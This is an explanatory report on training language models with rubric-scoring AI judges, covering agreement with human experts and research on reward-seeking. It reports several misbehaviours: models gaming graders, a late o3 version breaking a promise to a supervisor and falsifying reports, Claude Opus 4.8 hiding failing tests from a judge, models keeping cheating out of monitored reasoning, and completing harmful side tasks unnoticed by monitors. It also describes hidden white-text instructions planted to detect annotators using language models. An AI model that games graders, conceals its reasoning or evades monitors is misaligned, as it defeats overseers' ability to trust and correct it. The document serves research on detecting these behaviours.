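Fresh judges also need checking against people, because judges can agree with each other and disagree with readers. Seven AI judges ranked *CWF*, a system for writing popular science articles, and its rivals in broadly the same order. *CWF* (2026) also compared each judge with human scores and found that they matched well. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a more mixed result for research proposals. An AI judge put pairs of proposals in the same order as a human panel 80.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% for individual reviewers. But it picked the panel's favourite proposal only 55% of the time, against 70% for the reviewers. Judges agreed with people most on detail and clarity, and less on novelty and feasibility.

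A developer can also include some deliberately ruined answers to test whether the judge detects them. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), one judge, a version of the open model Zephyr from early in its training, preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

### Research plans: experts confirm a gain

The best evidence that people can recognise an improvement from rubric training comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a plan for a given research goal. A language model turned each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers into a goal and a ten-item rubric. One rubric, for a method of improving software documentation, required the method to run without manual work and to handle a large number of tools.

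The training judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy that could see the rubric. The judge credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of items credited, minus one point if the plan ran over 750 words.

The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the trained model's plans with the starting model's for 100 goals from papers outside the training set. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

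| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% (±5.3) |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When the experts marked the plans against the rubrics, the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the items and the starting model's met 73.8%. The experts marked leniently, crediting an item if the plan addressed it at all. They also rated the rubric items, which averaged 4.3 out of 5, and judged 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan.

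The last two rows of the table show where training failed. The plans became more thorough but also more complicated. The training judge scored them as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used as a check during training, scored them as getting worse on this measure. Claude's overall score also began to diverge from the training judge's at around step 120, so the researchers kept the checkpoint from step 100. They point out that a developer training one of the strongest models would have no stronger judge to use as a check, and so would need human experts during training too.

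The experts agreed about as often as they would have if each had voted independently, with a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan. In that case, about 34 goals would have produced a unanimous vote for its plan and 3 a unanimous vote against. The actual numbers were 31 and 2. Ties may hide some agreement, but the study is much better evidence that the plans improved on average than of which plan was better for any one goal.

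This limits how well any AI judge could match the experts. The researchers measured the match with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also collected each judge's preferences without the rubric on the full test sets for machine learning and medicine.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | κ | Prefers the trained model, machine learning | Prefers the trained model, medicine |
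|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 80.0% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 | 51.8% | 28.5% |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 | | |

The agreement figures overstate how well the judges predict expert preferences. The experts usually preferred the trained model, so a judge that always picked it would have matched their majority on roughly three quarters of the goals, about as often as GPT-5 did. κ corrects for this, and a value of 0.30 means that the judges' choices give some information about expert preferences but not much about any single pair.

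The judges were also stricter than the experts on rubric items. They agreed with the experts on 89% to 98% of the items the experts marked unmet, but on only 22% to 49% of those the experts marked met. A low rubric score from a model judge may therefore reflect the judge's strictness as much as the quality of the plan.

The medical results show why the acceptance test includes judgments both with and without the rubric. The researchers trained a separate model on medical papers. With the rubric, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that this model's plans met 43.5% of the items, compared with 38.8% for the starting model. Without the rubric, the same judge preferred the starting model's plans 71.5% of the time. That preference may be wrong, since Claude's preferences in machine learning matched the experts' no more often than chance. No medical researchers compared the plans, so the medical gain is unconfirmed.

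In a pilot of the expert study, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model to do the work. They then banned such use and added lines of white text to the instructions. One line asked for the phrase "light-weight to create" in the written justification. A person wouldn't see it, but a model that received the pasted text might obey it. Anyone who pays for expert judgments needs a safeguard like this, because otherwise the judgments may come from an AI.

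Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measures what experts expect to work. It is still the stronger kind of evidence, because the experts didn't build the model and the result didn't depend on the training judge.

### Paper sections: judges prefer the machine's version

In October 2026, another team at Meta (not the RubricHub team) reported a case where AI judges ranked a model's work above that of experts. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section in the ordinary way,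 the model's version scored higher every time.

The ordinary rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that the section should mention. They rewarded a replacement that summarised the whole paper and penalised the author for deliberately leaving out details. Training on such a reward would teach a policy to write more "AI slop", meaning fluent, low-quality machine prose. Biases in the judge may add to the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier findings that judges give higher scores than people do to text that the judges can easily predict.

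The team's remedy learns how to write rubrics from expert text:

1. Collect good human writing and split each piece into a context and a continuation. The team used published papers, fiction by authors with credentials such as a Pulitzer or Nobel prize, and highly rated Wikipedia articles.
2. Have a model write its own continuation from the same context.
3. Have a model write a rubric by following a set of standing instructions, and have a judge score both continuations with it. The gap is the human score minus the model's.
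4. Show another model the instructions, the gap and the cases that went wrong, and ask it to revise the instructions so that the gap grows for reasons of real quality. A length limit stops it from adding criteria without end.
5. Train the policy on the resulting rubrics, then look for a new gap between the experts and the improved policy.

In a first trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the gap between the human and model scores (human minus model) rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76 on papers not used to revise the rubrics. Most of the change came from the model's average score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The revised rubrics reward sections that stick to their purpose and include only selected details.

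The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on each kind of writing, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 graded the tests on a scale where the human text scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | Human votes, trained against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 16 to 2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | None |

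The figure for paper sections is the lowest of three scores, one for each round of rubrics. Using the lowest is sensible because one round of training raised the policy's score on the first set from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered it on the second from 10.4 to 7.0. The third set is the fairest test because the policy never trained on it. There the policy improved from 8.4 to 9.6, the same score as Claude Opus 5.5, so it has no lead over the best other model. The second set also ranked eight of the ten models above the human originals. Rubrics that expose one model's faults evidently don't always rank expert writing above another model's.

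Training made the sentences in the policy's stories longer, but the rubric score didn't reflect the change. They averaged 27.1 words after training, compared with 13.4 before training and 17.1 in the human originals. When Li and colleagues added a program-computed reward for resembling the human text on measures like sentence length, the average fell to 19.7 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

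The human evidence is thin. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced in September, based on 38 human judgments, that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". The researchers made all 38 judgments, 18 of them on sections of their own papers. They didn't know which model had written which text, but they had designed the rubrics and may prefer the kind of writing the rubrics reward. They also compared the trained model only with its starting model.

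The study reports no blind vote between the machine-written sections and the published ones. It assumes the published text is better because experts wrote it, which is reasonable for prize-winning fiction but less certain for the average introduction. One result supports this assumption. Under the learned rubrics, the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers and only 0.37 for badly written ones, as expected if the rubrics measure quality. But a model judge produced those scores too, and independent readers could have tested the assumption directly.

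### Why the two cases came out differently

In both studies, people preferred the trained model to the one it started from. The judges did worse in the second study partly because they had to compare model-written paper sections with human ones, and their bias toward machine-like prose counted against the human text. Goel and colleagues asked judges to choose between plans from two versions of one model, where the same bias would favour both about equally. Developers can therefore trust AI judges more when comparing two checkpoints than when claiming that a model writes as well as a person.

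The tasks also reward different things. A research plan usually improves when it deals with another constraint or rules out another explanation, which a rubric can list, whereas an introduction often improves when its author cuts something. The research plans also included too much, though to a lesser degree, and experts found them less feasible because of the unnecessary steps. Judges and experts are likely to disagree most on work where restraint matters, such as a short reply to a worried patient, so money for expert comparisons is best spent there.

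### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose experts really prefer the new model's answers 60% of the time. A test should detect this fairly reliably, and it should seldom report a preference when there is none. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting a real preference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of comparisons needed is then roughly

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

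where p is the true preference, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the two standards. For p = 0.6, the top line is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194.

| True preference for the new model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 194 |
| 70% | About 47 |
| 80% | About 20 |

With only 100 comparisons, a developer would miss a true 60% preference about half the time. The test needs 194 comparisons that don't end in a tie, or about 240 pairs if experts call one in five a tie. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes per comparison, and at that rate 194 comparisons take about 146 hours.

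The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. Three experts who read the same pair may agree because one answer is obviously bad, and their votes then carry less information than votes on three different pairs. If such votes have a correlation of 0.3, the total has to grow by a factor of 1.6, to about 310 votes on 104 prompts. Collecting one vote on each of 194 prompts is cheaper, though a few prompts with several votes help measure how much the experts agree.

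By this standard, Meta's 38 votes were enough to show a difference because the difference was large. A result of 16 to 2 is consistent with a true preference anywhere from 65% to 99%. The same number of votes would be of little use for comparing models of similar quality, where the true preference may be close to 60%.

A preference test is also a poor way to find rare errors. If one answer in a hundred contains dangerous advice, a sample of 194 answers has a 14% chance of including none of them, and a developer would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In medicine, developers therefore need a separate search for dangerous answers, using prompts chosen to provoke them.

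## What models learn about being graded

An acceptance test shows how a model behaves while it is being graded, which is the same behaviour that training rewards. A model that has learned to do good work and a model that has learned to please graders can therefore both pass. They behave differently only when graders reward something users don't want, or when the model isn't being graded.

### Gaming, grader awareness and reward-seeking

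People who say that a model games its reward can mean any of three things:

- it games a task, which means that it has a habit that earns undeserved reward, like the closing self-praise in CHERRL;
- it shows grader awareness, which means that it works out how its answer will be marked, in its written reasoning or only in its internal activations;
- it is reward-seeking, which means that it does what it believes the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else.

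A model can do one of these without the others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as its grader rewards what the developers want. A model can also think about its grader without acting on what the grader rewards.

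The judge exploitation described earlier is evidence of gaming, but not of grader awareness or reward-seeking. Training makes a phrase that earns false credit more common whether or not the policy has any notion of a judge. Most of the evidence for grader awareness and reward-seeking comes from coding, where the grader is usually software that runs tests, and it may not carry over to a judge that reads essays.

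In one clear example of reward-seeking, the researchers asked a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described an automatic grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and it answered 4.

### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

A single example like this could be a fluke, and a model that pleases its grader usually looks the same as one that serves its users. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes an experiment in which pleasing the grader and serving users conflict. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, used four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and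 included no safety training.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and act accordingly. They changed what the model had learned instead:

1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style, such as whether Python code puts text in single or double quotes.
2. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and papers about an invented world. In this world, OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher marks for single quotes, while another party wants double quotes. The other party was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
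3. One copy of o3 trained on these documents, about 20 million tokens in all. A second copy trained on a matching set in which the two parties' preferences were swapped.
4. Both copies wrote code for the same tasks. If the first copy used single quotes more often than the second, the model was siding with the grader.

The documents described only what each party preferred and never how an AI model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. They covered two parties because, when a simpler version described only one party's preference, models assumed that other parties shared it. One model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

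The team repeated this for three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions, training 36 copies of each version of o3. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. In the pairs that included the grader, the model's preference for the grader's side grew from the early versions to the late ones. In the three pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, preferences changed little.

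The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, and the last column compares the odds under the two sets of documents.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
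|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks made little difference. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its word. Both sets of documents discuss honesty, so their topic alone can't explain the difference. A second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

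### How well the o3 result holds up

The pairs without the grader are the most useful control. If late versions had only absorbed documents better, or reasoned longer and so remembered more of them, their preferences should have grown in those pairs too. The researchers also examined these explanations separately and found that none accounted for the change.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to a preference for the grader that gpt-oss-120b already had. A less favourable explanation is that the method is biased towards the grader.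 That bias could make o3's preference for the grader look too strong at any one point in training, but it wouldn't explain why the preference grew from one version of o3 to the next.

Redwood Research, another safety group, provided a harder check with two models it had trained to cheat on software tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's use of a style shifted towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three pairs that included the grader.

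| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the ways these models cheated, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a few tricks, at least within coding.

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller or uncertain on ordinary agent programming and on coding mixed with moral dilemmas. The versions tested had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

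Another doubt is how deeply the documents change a model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that facts learned this way behave much like real knowledge. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a case where documents had less influence than the researchers hoped. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents in which cheating on tests was compatible with being a well-behaved AI, then rewarded it for passing coding tests that were deliberately wrong. The documents didn't stop the cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. If the change in beliefs is only superficial, Højmark and colleagues' method may miss some reward-seeking, though shallow beliefs are a less likely explanation for a gap as large as 87% against 9%.

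### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model in May, calls speculation about graders the most concerning trend in that model's training. The researchers measured this in two ways. They had another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand training episodes and flag worrying behaviour. They also recorded Opus 4.8's activations at 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of episodes, and used a tool to translate the activations into short text descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether each description showed reasoning about a grader.

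| What the researchers counted | Where they looked | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task | Written reasoning | About 0.1% |
| Awareness of a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned and the model never wrote about | Activations | About 5% |
| Awareness that seemed aimed at exploiting the grader | Activations | 0.5% |

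The rows count different things, so the 5% doesn't mean the model hid 50 times as much scheming as it wrote down. Most of the awareness in the activations didn't look exploitative. Anthropic thinks the 5% could be too low, because the researchers sampled only a few tokens per episode. It also doesn't yet trust the method to give precise rates.

The written examples look like guesses at a rubric. In one, the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. There was no mention of grading in the prompt, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks" and ticked off each item. In another, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might be running behind, and didn't ask the user about the date.

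Anthropic found no clear cases of such open speculation in the final model, and reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models on most measures, including misleading claims about whether a task had succeeded. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being graded, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, review its draft, and the review noted that Anthropic had not tested specifically for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, adds that most of the AI evaluators were Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

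In a related experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal signals connected with being evaluated and reran 200 test scenarios. The model became moderately more willing to deceive, leave out important information and help with misuse. Suppressing unrelated signals had a similar but mostly smaller effect, and every kind of suppression made the model's output somewhat worse, so some of the change comes from damage to the model. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being evaluated may make the model modestly more honest.

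In one incident during internal use at Anthropic, a language model acting as judge checked whether Opus 4.8 had finished its work and kept sending it back because some tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script that sent these messages, decided the judge was wrong, and planned its output so that the part the judge could read would no longer show the failures. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. Unlike a rubric judge in training, this judge ran on a computer that Opus 4.8 could search.

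### The same measurements on Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic published a longer study of grader awareness in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5. The study found that awareness grew during training, differed between kinds of coding environment, and was lower in deployment settings than in training. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% showed actively exploitative awareness. These figures can't be compared with the 5% and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which were averages over a much broader sample of training.

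Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has evidence that the model's awareness of being graded affects its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Thinking about the grader therefore seems to have helped it earn reward, at least in coding. The card reports no new concerning alignment properties, and in its general tests of behaviour, Anthropic found the model roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

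### What spreads when a model learns to cheat

Researchers have also studied whether learning to cheat a grader makes a model worse in other ways, by causing the cheating on purpose. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where software tests were the graders and those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as intended, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code for AI safety research.

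Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Cheating largely stopped leading to other misbehaviour when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although the model kept cheating. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes partly from rewarding something the model treats as forbidden. Højmark and colleagues note that this remedy, called inoculation prompting, can still leave some unwanted behaviour.

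The failure in *Shallow Beliefs* is surprising because its documents carried much the same message as the successful instruction. One possible explanation is that an instruction in the prompt applies directly to the task, while the model may not recall background reading when it needs it. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that their models could answer direct questions about the documents but often failed to use that knowledge in complicated tasks.

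In a different experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model on documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then taught it to exploit 47 of them. The model went on to exploit the other five, and also new errors that the researchers introduced later. It had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, although the researchers had built that aim in deliberately and used a simulated reward model. The experiment shows that a model can learn to seek high scores from an AI judge in this way, but not that ordinary rubric training produces this aim.

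In Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, grader awareness rose during training without a matching rise in observed bad behaviour. The difference may come from how clearly wrong the rewarded act is. Sabotaging a test is clearly cheating, but guessing that an unclear request will be marked on a particular detail is close to what a conscientious worker does. On this view, a rubric that rewards long answers teaches little besides padding, because padding isn't forbidden. A rubric whose judge rewards invented citations is riskier, because the model has learned elsewhere that inventing them is dishonest. These are inferences from experiments with other graders.

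### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The o3 result raises the question of why reinforcement learning would make a model care about its grader. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The mathematics of spreading traits is simple. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is as the covariance between the trait and the reward, multiplied by the size of the training step. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

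p(1 − p) × d

where p is the share of answers with the trait and d is how much more reward those answers earn on average. Suppose 20% of answers involve reasoning about the grader and earn 0.1 more than the rest. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. If only one answer in a thousand has the trait, the covariance is about 0.0001, so the trait grows about 160 times more slowly at first. If no answer has it, nothing happens.

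Training can make a trait more or less common even when the reward doesn't depend on it directly. In a small simulation with GRPO, the reward depended only on the quality of each action, and the trait was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative, and these changes closely matched the equation.

Task variety matters because a strategy that works on every task gets more training than a habit that suits only one kind. As a simplified example, suppose that task-specific good habits start out 1,000 times more common than reasoning about the grader, and that both get the same extra reward. Suppose also that the run is long enough to multiply the frequency of a strategy that helps on every task by about 22,000 (e¹⁰). If there are four kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them gets a quarter of the training, so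 its frequency grows by about 12 times (e²·⁵).

| Kinds of task | Growth of the task-specific habit | Growth of grader reasoning | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 times | 22,026 times | The habit, 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 148 times | 22,026 times | The habit, about 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 12 times | 22,026 times | Grader reasoning, about 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 22,026 times | Grader reasoning, about 8 to 1 |

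The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more careful and gives a similar result. Reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

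The argument makes four assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

It assumes that reasoning about graders is one strategy that carries over between tasks. Redwood's cheating models support this within coding, but the weaker growth on some of o3's tasks suggests it carries over only partly. Anthropic's finding that awareness is lower in deployment than in training also suggests the strategy is tied to particular settings.

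It assumes that the strategy exists before training begins. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI training, so the strategy's starting frequency is probably above zero, but it will differ from one model to the next. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting model strongly influences what training later amplifies. Developers may therefore have more influence before reinforcement learning than during it.

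The idea that training teaches models to think about the grader assumes that doing so earns more reward than trying honestly. When a grader rewards what the user wants, a model can earn just as much by reading the request carefully. But when Anthropic suppressed its model's representation of a grader, reward fell, which suggests that thinking about the grader does earn more in some coding environments. Better graders would reduce this advantage.

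It also assumes that seeking reward is the general strategy that will spread. This seems the weakest assumption, because working out what the user wants also helps with every task, so varied training should favour it for the same reason. The mathematics predicts that general strategies spread, but not which ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related point as a warning, that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and each carries different risks.

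Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on medicine, law and writing as well as coding, which makes training more varied. They also make the reward depend on a list of criteria that the policy never sees, so the policy can score well by guessing what is on it. Both are reasons to look for reward-seeking in models trained with rubrics, though neither shows that rubric training creates it. Using several judges makes it less useful for the policy to learn one judge's quirks, but by the argument above it could also make it more useful to work out which judge is grading.

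### When the judge reads the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often shows that they are aware of the grader. A developer who notices a model planning to cheat may want to penalise the plan by having a judge score the reasoning too. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in 2025 while training a reasoning model to program. Software tests were the main grader, and a second language model read the reasoning for signs of cheating. At first, the model being trained often wrote that it meant to cheat. After the researchers made the second model's verdict part of the reward, the model being trained stopped writing down its intention but continued to cheat at a significant rate.

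The judge scored only what the policy wrote about cheating, so training changed what the policy wrote. Cheating that the tests didn't catch still earned reward, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to leave the cheating out of the reasoning. A gap in a rubric works the same way. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on the model's reasoning.

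Opus 4.8 is more likely to complete a harmful task unnoticed when a monitor can't read its reasoning. Anthropic told the model to do an ordinary task and a harmful one at the same time without making a monitoring model suspicious. Opus 4.8 finished the harmful task unnoticed in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 12% when Opus 4.8 could plan in private. At the highest effort setting, it mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning in roughly 93% of attempts, even though the researchers had told it that the monitor would read that reasoning. Mythos Preview did so in only about 21%, so a stronger model can be much better at keeping a harmful task out of its reasoning.

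Judges aren't the only cause of less informative reasoning. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. Reading the reasoning also misses some of what is there, as in the 5% of Opus 4.8's episodes with unwritten awareness. Højmark and colleagues found that, in tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Counting such mentions would hardly have distinguished the versions, though they behaved very differently in the promise test.

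For rubric training, the simplest rule is to show the judge only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. Developers who want the model to explain itself can write criteria for the explanation in the final answer, which users read anyway. The rule doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because the same network writes both, and a penalty on something in the answer may also make it rarer in the reasoning.

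### The worried reading and the sceptical reading

Those who are worried point first to models' growing attention to their graders during training. Over one production run, o3 became much more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted, and Anthropic's models showed growing awareness of graders during theirs. METR, an organisation that tests leading models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. In that case, the grader was a set of hidden software tests. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research and a member of the o3 team, adds that models search their environment for a literal "grader" and seem to reason about the likely graders of whole types of task.

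If a model mainly aims to satisfy its grader, a good result on a safety test shows only that it recognised what the test rewarded. Training against the misbehaviour may not help, because the model can learn which situations are graded and change its behaviour only in those. The misbehaviour would then appear where nobody can check the work. For a model that does scientific research or gives medical advice, that could include much of its important work. Developers are also scaling up reinforcement learning, which seems to produce reward-seeking.

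The measurements could all be correct and this conclusion still be wrong. The versions of o3 had no safety training, and the grader in the documents was a code grader from the setting where the model had trained. It is reasonable for a model trained entirely on automatically graded code to treat what the grader rewards as the real specification of a coding task. That doesn't show that it would betray a user in a conversation about something else. Students also think about what the examiner wants, and most of them don't falsify reports. In Anthropic's models, the awareness that looked exploitative was rare outside a group of risky coding environments. Awareness was also lower in deployment, and measured honesty improved while talk of graders increased.

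The promise test is the strongest answer to sceptics, because breaking a promise is dishonest whatever the coding conventions are. But the test used one model family before its safety training, on a task graded by software, and these limits are the best argument against greater concern. Reward-seeking has therefore been shown in coding, but its extent in released models and in models trained on rubrics is still unknown.

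A developer could test a rubric-trained policy by adapting the method used on o3. For example, one set of documents could describe AI judges that prefer headings and readers who prefer plain paragraphs, and a second set could swap those preferences. The developer would train copies of an early and a late checkpoint on each set, then compare how often the copies use headings on ordinary prompts. If the gap between the copies trained on different sets were larger for the late checkpoint, that would suggest rubric training had taught the policy to follow its judge. The developer would also need a control with a different pair of parties, such as readers and a fictional law. Finding no increase in the gap would mean little unless the copies could recall what the documents said.
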